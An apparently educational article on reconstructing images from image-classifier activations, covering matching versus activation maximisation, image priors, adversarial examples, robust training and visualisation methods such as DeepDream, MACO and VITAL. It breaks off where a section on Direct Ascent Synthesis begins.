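# Reconstructing the inputs a classifier responds to from its internal activations

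## What it means to invert a classifier's activations

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "cat" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple calculations using constants adjusted during training on many labelled pictures. Between the picture and the label, the network produces thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Inverting these activations means finding a picture that would produce them. Researchers do this because people can inspect a picture by eye, but not a list of activations. How much the picture reveals about the network depends on how the researcher made it and what they take it to show.

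### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a classifier for them turns 3,072 numbers into ten. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three classes and a four-pixel image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get the score for "cat", the classifier multiplies these values by the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, sums the products and adds a constant, 1.1, which gives −96.8. Another set of weights gives "dog" a score of 437.9, the highest of the three, so the classifier labels the image "dog".

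A neural network stacks such weighted sums in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the unit's activation for that image, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. In a convolutional network, the design behind most work on this subject, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and the resulting sheet of activations is called a channel. "Unit" can mean a single neuron or a whole channel. Such networks can be small. A demonstration on the website of a Stanford computer-vision course sorts CIFAR-10 images with 17 layers and 7,000 adjustable parameters.

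The network's final linear layer produces one score per class. *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) calls these scores logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For instance, logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001.

Almost every method of inversion also needs the gradient of an activation with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the activation rises as that value rises. In the four-pixel classifier, the gradient of the cat score is simply its weights, so raising the fourth pixel by one step adds 2 to the score, and raising the second by one step subtracts 0.5. In a network with ReLUs, the gradient changes from image to image because different images set different units to zero. *Deep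 Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient of a class score in two ways. It followed the gradient step by step to produce a new image with a high score. It also displayed the gradient for a given photograph as a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. A saliency map is not an inversion because it describes an existing image instead of producing a new one.

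### Matching an activation vector and maximising a unit

A researcher can ask for an image in two ways. One is to feed a photograph $x_0$ to the network, record the activation vector $\Phi(x_0)$ of some layer, put the photograph aside and look for an image whose activations at that layer agree with the record. This is matching, and "inversion" in the strict sense refers to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, posed it as a minimisation, which with their choice of distance reads

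$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

The first term measures how far the activations are from the recorded ones. The second, $R(x)$, penalizes images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ wildly, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Any constraint that favours natural-looking images is called an image prior.

The other way starts without a photograph. The researcher picks a unit or a class and looks for the image that makes its activation $a(x)$ as large as possible, again usually with a prior:

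$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - R(x).$$

This is activation maximisation as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe it in their survey of the method, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. An image made this way to show what a unit responds to is called a feature visualisation.

The same search procedure can be used for matching and maximising, but the two tasks are used to answer different questions. Matching fixes a whole vector, often thousands of numbers, and the result helps show how much of one photograph the layer has kept. Although the result can be compared with the original photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, measured success by comparing activations, because an image that differs from the photograph but produces the same activations reveals information the layer has discarded.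 Maximising pushes one number upwards and does not constrain any other unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the unit for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike.

The resulting image also depends on whether we maximise a class's logit or its probability. A class's probability can rise without any change in its own logit if other logits fall. If the second of the three logits above falls from 5.1 to 0 and the others stay the same, the probability of the first class rises from 0.13 to 0.95. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives this as the standard explanation for why maximising a logit tends to yield better-looking images than maximising a probability. It also mentions another possible explanation, that softmax makes the optimisation harder.

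### Three pixels and one unit

Neither task has a unique answer in general, and a network with three pixels and one unit is enough to show why. Let the pixels $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ lie between 0 and 1, and let the unit compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Suppose the recorded activation is $h = 0.5$. This is positive, so the ReLU left the sum unchanged and $x_1 + x_2 = 1.5$. Every image that satisfies this equation is a pre-image of 0.5, meaning an input that produces that activation. The third pixel can take any value because the unit ignores it. The activation alone gives no reason to prefer one of these images to another.

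A prior determines which of the inputs that match the activation is chosen. If the researcher prefers small pixel values, and so minimises $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, the answer is $(0.75, 0.75, 0)$. If the researcher instead expects an image near $(0.7, 0.4, 1)$ and takes the closest pre-image to it, the first two pixels fall short of 1.5 by 0.4, each makes up half the gap, and the answer is $(0.9, 0.6, 1)$. Both reconstructions reproduce the activation exactly, although the third pixel is black in one and white in the other. The activation determines only that the first two pixels sum to 1.5. The prior determines the rest, including the equality of the first two pixels in the first answer. Somebody who saw only that answer might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to a dark third pixel.

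Maximising the activation has the same problem. The largest possible activation is $h = 1$, at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with any $x_3$. If pixel values were not capped at 1, the activation could grow without bound, so even the brightness of the result reflects a constraint from outside the unit.

An activation of zero narrows down the image even less, because it implies only that $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, which holds for half of all possible images. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) states that a positive output from a single ReLU has one possible input, while an output of zero could come from any non-positive number. More units narrow the possibilities. If a second unit, $k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has an activation of 0.1 and $h = 0.5$, then $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.7$. The third pixel could still have any value, because neither unit depends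 on it.

In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to a real layer. Each active unit contributes an equation and each inactive unit an inequality, and one can add prior conditions on the pixels. They trained a network with 3,500 first-layer units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When a digit activated at least 784 units, there were enough equations to determine the image uniquely. Between 723 and 784 active units, the outcome varied with the digit, and below 723 the pre-images were unbounded. In another network, with only 100 first-layer units, they altered a "3" into a "6" and into a "4" without changing any first-layer activation, so the later layers computed the same values for all three images.

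Deep layers of full-sized classifiers also leave much of the input undetermined. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) took the 1,000 numbers that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, produced just before softmax, and recovered five different images from them. The five were practically equivalent to the network. Some of this ambiguity is intended, because a classifier should still label a cat as a cat when it moves to the left or the light changes. One use of a prior is to fill in detail that the layer dropped because classification did not need it. The more detail the prior adds, the better the picture looks, but the less of it comes from the network. *Feature Visualization* notes that the strongest priors, which are learned from real photographs, give the most realistic results but make it hard to know which parts come from the network.

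### Adversarial examples, noise and robustness

How recognisable these images are also depends on how the classifier was trained, and the relevant training methods were developed in response to a defect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could change a correctly classified photograph so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, yet make the network give a wrong label of their choosing. In one set of pictures, every label became "ostrich". They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a panda: the network labels the original correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. This is the reverse of the three digits that shared their activations, where a large change to the image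 left the activations unchanged.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit sums 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. If every pixel with a positive weight increases by 0.01 and every pixel with a negative weight decreases by 0.01, each change is too small to see, but together they raise the sum by about 3.07. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.06.

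Adversarial examples matter for inversion because a search for an image that excites a unit can find the same kind of invisible change. Nguyen and colleagues note that activation maximisation easily produces an adversarial example when it starts from a real photograph, and often produces meaningless high-frequency noise when it starts from a random image without a prior. Below, a "standard classifier" is one trained on ordinary images with no defence against such changes. Three techniques aim to produce classifiers that resist them better.

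Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst small alteration of it that an attack can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed it as one optimisation nested inside another. For $n$ training images it reads

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{d_i \in S} \; \ell(w;\, x_i + d_i,\, y_i).$$

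Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image and $y_i$ its correct label. The loss $\ell$ is large when the network with weights $w$ gets the label wrong, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes $d_i$, such as all those that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network labels even the attacked images correctly. In practice the attack only approximates the worst case, and the protection is partial. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

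Noise training adds random Gaussian noise to the training images without changing their labels. It doesn't require generating adversarial examples and takes little more computation than ordinary training. Small noise does little to protect against adversarial examples, as the arithmetic above shows. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with two kinds of random pixel noise within the same limits left it at 86.2% and 90.4%. That result may not hold for stronger noise.

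Randomised smoothing works on a classifier after training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier $g$ through an ordinary classifier $f$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent answer. A close variant averages the classifier's scores over the copies instead of counting votes. The noise can be much larger than the adversarial changes it guards against, and in effect masks them. Smoothing leaves the weights of $f$ unchanged, but it is often combined with noise training, which changes them. Cohen and colleagues used both, because a network trained without noisy images may not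 label them correctly.

A classifier whose output changes little under small changes to the input is a robust classifier, whichever of these methods made it so.

### Four claims an image might support

Showing that a network recognises dogs by their faces takes more evidence than a reconstructed image with a dog's face in it. Several weaker claims come before that conclusion, and each step in the sequence needs evidence that the one before it does not.

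1. Existence: some input produces this activation.
2. Response: the unit responds to this pattern in natural images.
3. Dependence: the classifier's decision depends on the pattern.
4. Mechanism: the network computes its decision by these steps.

The existence claim is the easiest to check, by feeding the image back into the network and reading off the activation. It can hold even for images that people can't recognize. For example, Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as "bell pepper" but that looks like noise to people. The claim can also fail, since a researcher may ask for an activation that no image produces, such as $h = 5$ for the three-pixel unit.

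To check a claim about what a unit responds to, the researcher has to look at photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose synthetic image, with two eyes and downward-curving edges, suggested the top of a dog's head. Further synthetic images, made to differ from one another, suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. Photographs alone can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible, and a synthetic image may help to separate them. Szegedy and colleagues found that the photographs that most activated a unit shared an evident theme, but so did those that most activated a random combination of units, and neither theme explained how the network behaved on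 other inputs.

The dependence claim concerns what happens after the unit responds. A unit may react reliably to fur while the later layers multiply its activation by zero, so the label would be the same without it. Supporting the claim requires changing the pattern or the unit's activation and checking whether the decision changes. An image that maximises a class logit is not enough, because a pattern that raises the score in a synthetic image may be too faint or too rare in photographs to determine any decision there.

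The mechanism claim is the most demanding, and reconstructions from a single unit cannot establish it. The three-pixel unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Another network could take the larger of $x_1 + x_2$ and 1, and then subtract 1. The two results agree for every image, so every activation has the same pre-images in both networks, and any inversion method that uses only those activations and their gradients will return the same pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) made a related distinction between their method, which was meant to show what information an output preserves, and one that traces activity back through the intermediate layers to show how the network obtained the output. Inverting several layers in turn adds some constraint, since it shows what information survives at each stage, but a researcher has to examine or alter the computation itself to find out which operations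 carried the information there.

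## Images found by gradient search

A gradient search starts from a picture and changes its pixels in many small steps, each meant to bring the activations closer to a target. It needs only the classifier and its gradients, not a second network trained to produce pictures. The basic search has hardly changed since 2009. Researchers have mostly changed the constraints on it, because an unconstrained search usually produces noise.

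### The search, step by step

The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

1. Choose a starting image, such as random noise, a uniform grey or a photograph.
2. Feed it to the network and read off the activations of interest.
3. Compute the matching or maximising objective, including any penalties on the image.
4. Calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel, working backwards from the chosen layer to the image.
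5. Move all the pixels a small step, against the gradient when matching and along it when maximising.
6. Apply any further constraint, such as a slight blur, and go back to step 2 until the objective stops improving.

The three-pixel unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ illustrates one round of the search. Suppose the recorded activation is 0.5 and the search starts at $(0.6, 0.6, 0.3)$, where $h = 0.2$. The squared distance is 0.09 and its gradient is $(-0.6, -0.6, 0)$. Subtracting a quarter of this gradient gives $(0.75, 0.75, 0.3)$, which produces the recorded 0.5. The third pixel keeps its starting value, so the starting image acts as a prior even when the researcher adds no other. A search that started at $(0.2, 0.3, 0.3)$ would not move, because the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero there.

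In a full-sized network, the search generally finds a local optimum, meaning an image that no small change improves. Different starting images can therefore lead to different results, so researchers often run the search several times to see how much the results vary.

### What the layers of a classifier keep

For matching, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) minimised

$$\frac{\|\Phi(\sigma x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \sum_k |x_k|^6 \;+\; \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \Big[(x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2\Big]^{\beta/2}.$$

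Here $\Phi_0$ is the recorded activation vector, $x$ is the image with the average training image subtracted, and $\sigma$ scales $x$ to the typical size of a photograph. Dividing the squared distance by $\|\Phi_0\|^2$ makes it comparable between layers with large and small activations. The second term keeps pixels within a normal range of brightness, since doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64. The third term, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

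The exponent $\beta$ controls how heavily the third term penalizes sharp edges relative to gradual ones. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1, the penalty with $\beta = 1$ is the same whether the row rises in one jump or in four equal steps. With $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 1 for the jump and only 0.25 for the four steps together. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ left isolated bright spikes in the reconstructions. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but blurred the edges, a tradeoff they accepted.

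Each search started from random noise and used momentum, so every step followed a weighted average of recent gradients instead of the latest one alone. The classifier was a copy of AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, whose units each receive input from the whole image. The searches inverted 20 successive stages, counting operations such as ReLU separately, for each of 100 photographs.

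The first few stages kept nearly everything, and their reconstructions looked like the original photographs. Reconstructions from the later convolutional layers were still faithful but increasingly fuzzy. From the fully connected layers, with 4,096 activations each, the search returned an arrangement of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes. These layers had therefore kept the kinds of parts in the photograph but lost much of the information about their position, size and number. Even the 1,000 numbers at the end of the network retained some visual elements, including distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the classes.

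Inverting only some of a layer's channels can show how the network divides information between channels. AlexNet's early channels form two groups that do not exchange information for the first several stages. Reconstructions from one group contained mostly colour, while those from the other contained sharper edges and differences in brightness, although nobody had designed the groups to specialise in this way.

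Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the error by dividing the remaining mismatch in activations by the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. The error rarely exceeded 20%, and it averaged 8.5% for the last layer. But they had set the smoothing penalty 100 times higher for the late layers than for the earliest ones, partly by judging which images looked best, so some of the smoothness of the late reconstructions may come from the penalty. When they used the weak penalty on the last layer, the error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

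### Maximising a unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximisation its name. They looked for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x),$$

where $h$ is a unit's weighted sum before the nonlinearity and $\rho$ is the average length of a training image, treated as a vector of pixels. Without a fixed length, the search could raise $h$ simply by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit, $h(x) = w \cdot x$ plus a constant, and the solution is $\rho w / \|w\|$, which is a picture of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues took gradient steps from random noise and rescaled the image to length $\rho$ after each one.

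"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" (2009) reports that, of nine random starts for each unit, most led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised the researchers, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. The networks were small and trained without labels, on handwritten digits and on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, so the results did not show that large classifiers would behave the same way.

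*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* brought the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Instead of fixing the length of the image $I$, it subtracted a penalty from the class logit $S_c$:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|^2.$$

The search started from the average training image, which corresponds to $I = 0$. At a peak of this objective, the gradients of the logit and the penalty balance, so $\partial S_c / \partial I = 2\lambda I$. Each pixel differs from the average image in proportion to the logit's sensitivity to that pixel. The penalty applies to each pixel separately, so it is no larger for speckle than for a smooth patch with the same total energy. The resulting images contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces and fox ears, several of which could appear in one image.

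### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, then repeated the search of *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* with small changes, this time maximising a class's probability. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable to people, but the classifier assigned them to the class with 99.99% probability.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* also describes images made by evolution, which does not use gradients. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, made random changes to one of them, and replaced a class's current image whenever the new one received a higher probability for that class. When it changed pixels independently, it needed fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that a digit classifier labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet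 classifier was harder to fool, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. The algorithm did better when it evolved formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tend to give symmetrical and repeating shapes. Median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the evolved patterns contained features of their target class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, though people would not have guessed the labels from the images. Many images also repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tended to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects.

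Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns to separate the training classes from one another, and one distinctive feature may be enough for that. To do this, it divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and the region it gives to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region can receive a very high probability even if it is far from any photograph. The region also overlaps between networks to some extent. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images they evolved on GoogLeNet, a later design, against about 0.1% expected by chance.

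Retraining gave only limited protection against fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for these images to the digit classifier, then repeatedly retrained it and evolved new ones, which still fooled it after 15 rounds. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, retraining cut the median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the extra class. It had learned to detect that style of picture in general, as well as the images that had fooled the earlier network.

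If most high-scoring images are unrecognisable, activation maximisation needs a goal besides a high score to find a recognisable one. In one gradient search, adding a penalty made the images more recognisable and slightly lowered the classifier's confidence.

### Why the noise is fine-grained

*Feature Visualization* points to layers that skip positions as one possible reason why gradient searches in particular produce fine-grained noise in convolutional networks. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two placements of the filter and the pixels between fall under only one. The gradient adds up the contributions of all placements, so it tends to alternate between large and small values, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the image.

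Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively offered a second explanation in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. Photographs contain much more coarse structure than fine detail. In the first layer of their networks, the five filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. Fine detail may therefore need larger weights in the next layer to have a comparable influence there. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would then favour fine detail.

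Neither explanation can be complete, because Nguyen and colleagues also found unrecognisable images with evolutionary searches, which did not use gradients. High-scoring noise images exist regardless of the search method, and using the gradient may only make them quicker to find.

### Blurring, shifting and changing coordinates

From 2015 onwards, researchers introduced constraints that penalise fine detail directly, require the image to keep producing the response when it is moved slightly, or change the coordinates used for the gradient steps. Many methods combine these constraints.

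Yosinski and colleagues alternated each gradient step with an operation $r$ that made the image slightly more natural:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right),$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation and $\eta$ the step size. They tried four such operations. Shrinking all values slightly stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Blurring suppresses fine patterns before they can build up. A third operation sets the faintest pixels to zero, and a fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation, so that the background stays empty unless the unit responds to it. The four worked best together. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognisable and complementary pictures, among them a gorilla drawn in sparse outline and another in soft masses. Since they chose the settings for recognisability,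 the fact that the images are recognisable is weak evidence about the network.

Synthetic images could reveal features that a short list of photographs missed. One channel in AlexNet's fifth layer responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of the nine photographs that activated it most contained flowers. But the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket, which the synthetic images partly showed.

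Blurring removes real edges along with the noise. Jitter, which shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step of the search, avoids some of this. A fine checkerboard moved by one pixel becomes its own negative, so changes that strengthen it at one position weaken it at the next and tend to cancel. An eye or a wheel has almost the same effect on the classifier after a small shift, so the search keeps strengthening it. In a 2016 comparison on AlexNet's "tree frog" unit, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures.

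Jitter came from *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post behind the images that became known as DeepDream. The post's first searches were for images of single classes, starting from noise and requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated. The images for "dumbbell" included weightlifters' arms, and Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Arms evidently raised the score in these images, but the images did not show whether the classifier would miss a dumbbell on its own.

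DeepDream starts from a photograph or painting and changes it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer already responds to. *Feature Visualization* writes this objective as the sum of the layer's squared activations. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so the units that are already most active get the strongest push. If part of a cloud weakly excites units for birds, each step makes it more bird-like and excites them further, until a detailed bird appears. Low layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers added whole animals and buildings. The results give a rough idea of the kind of feature each layer handles, but they depend heavily on the starting picture. Horizons, for example, tended to fill with towers.

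*Feature Visualization* also changed the coordinates of the search, adjusting an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions, and these coefficients record how strong each wave is and where its crests lie. The search first scales the coefficients so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy in typical photographs. A step of a given size then changes coarse structure more than fine detail. The search changes the colour coordinates in a similar way, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together in photographs.

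The new coordinates change which images the search reaches first, though it can still reach every image, including noisy ones. *Feature Visualization* does not settle whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different optima, but the new coordinates seemed to reduce the noise when all other constraints were switched off. The paper's standard procedure ran for 2,560 steps. At each step it padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding off.

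### Inverting averaged activations

A picture of one unit, or of one photograph's activations, shows a very small part of what a network does. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped whole layers of GoogLeNet. They fed it one million ImageNet photographs and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each, which gave a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and searched for an image to represent each average.

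Their search is a compromise between matching and maximising. If $v$ is a cell's average and $h$ is the activation vector of the current image at some position, it maximises

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}},$$

which equals $h \cdot v$ multiplied by the $n$-th power of the cosine of the angle between them. The image has to produce strong activations in roughly the same proportions as the average, but does not have to reproduce its exact values. In a middle layer, the resulting map had regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text and people, each blending into the next. In a later layer, sand and water, which had been separate, appeared together in a single cell that supported the class "sandbar".

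An average can hide differences between the vectors it combines, and there may be no photograph that produces that average. Carter and colleagues warned that a badly chosen grid can conceal important features, and that the map covers only activations that occur in the sampled photographs. Each cell's label names the class that its average most supports, as estimated by a linear approximation of all the layers above.

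Carter and colleagues tested some of what the maps suggested. One cell that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale" had a picture resembling both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and the patches produced the intended label about two times in five, or about one in two with the best size and corner. They compared each with a patch of random noise to check that the effect did not come just from covering up the whale. The results from the altered photographs support the claim that this one network's labels depend on such visual features, while the atlas helped choose which alterations to try. They noted that many comparisons between classes yielded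 no such patch.

### MACO: a fixed amount of detail at every scale

The procedure in *Feature Visualization* worked less well on later and larger networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them together. On average, the resulting images had much more energy in fine detail than photographs do. Random shifts and rotations were no longer enough to suppress this noise.

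Their method, MACO, makes this excess impossible. Each Fourier coefficient can be written as $r e^{i\varphi}$, where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of a wave and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and never changes it. The search starts from random phases and adjusts only those:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big].$$

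$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the coefficients back into an image, and $\tau$ takes a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, and adds slight noise. MACO adjusts phase and not magnitude because people in studies of human vision recognised objects mainly by phase. It also adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel over the 256 steps of the search and makes the pixels with small totals transparent, so the viewer sees mainly the parts that affected the result.

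Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier method on three networks. They measured how far an image's activations lie from those of real photographs of the class, where lower is better. MACO scored between 1,097 and 1,473, and the Fourier method between 1,815 and 1,837. The gap was smaller on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure that compares two collections of images through their activations in a separate network. For one of the three networks, the FID was 312.7 with MACO and 318.2 with the Fourier method. Other classifiers also recognised MACO's images more often. For images made from a ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, six other classifiers gave the intended label 82–97% of the time with MACO and 20–64% with the Fourier method.

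In one experiment, 174 people chose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite a unit more, some of them after seeing images made for that unit. People who saw MACO's images chose correctly more often than people who saw Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. The transparency mask made no significant difference.

MACO's fixed magnitudes also rule out some images that a unit might respond to. For example, MACO can never produce evenly spaced stripes across the whole image, because all their energy is in a few spatial frequencies.

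### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) searched for an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising activation. They observed that maximisation favours repetition, since twenty dog's eyes may excite a unit more than one does. For a class, VITAL uses a random selection of photographs of that class, and for an inner unit, it uses the parts of training photographs that excite the unit most.

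VITAL compares the distributions of a channel's activations in the synthetic image and in reference photographs by sorting them. Suppose a channel has the activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions in the synthetic image, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 in a reference photograph. VITAL sorts both lists and matches them by rank, so the smallest synthetic value gets the smallest reference value as its target, and so on. The targets are therefore 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is the average squared difference, about 0.037. With several photographs, VITAL averages their sorted lists first. The loss depends on how often a value occurs, but not on where in the image it occurs. If only a few positions in real dog photographs strongly excite a channel for eyes, an image covered in eyes has a high loss. The search sums the losses over several layers and adds weak penalties on total variation and the size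 of pixel values.

Photographs also excite channels unrelated to the target unit. Pictures that excite a unit for animal ears often contain grass, and matching all the activations would put grass into the generated image. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit, before comparing the distributions.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often class images received the intended label from the network under study and from CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions. The table gives the percentages for a ResNet and a large vision transformer. DeepInversion, an earlier method, maximises the logit but also uses activation statistics, and it does not work on transformers.

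| Images | ResNet50: own label | ResNet50: CLIP's label | ViT-L-32: own label | ViT-L-32: CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

The figures for MACO are far below those in its own paper, where other classifiers recognised most of its ResNet images. The two teams used different versions of the network and different software, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that rankings of these methods depend a good deal on who runs them and with what settings.

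In a study, 58 participants rated how well class images matched a given word and how well images of inner units matched the photographs that activated those units. VITAL's images received many more high ratings than those of the other methods. When participants described class images in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer in meaning to the true label, with a median similarity more than 0.2 higher.

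These results show that people can recognise what VITAL's images depict, but part of what they recognise may come from the reference photographs. When VITAL visualises a class without relevance weights, its loss compares activations only at layers below the output and ignores the weights that turn those activations into the class's logit. A classifier that identified jaguars by their spots alone could therefore still yield an image with four legs, as long as its inner layers carried information about legs. The network labels the images correctly, which confirms the existence claim but does not show which parts of the picture the decision depended on. For inner units, the relevance weights make the search depend on the target unit, but the result then also depends on how well the relevance estimates work.

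### Direct Ascent Synthesis: many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, obtained natural-looking pictures without using any photographs as references. They build the image from layers of different resolution, the coarsest a single pixel and the finest 224 by 224:

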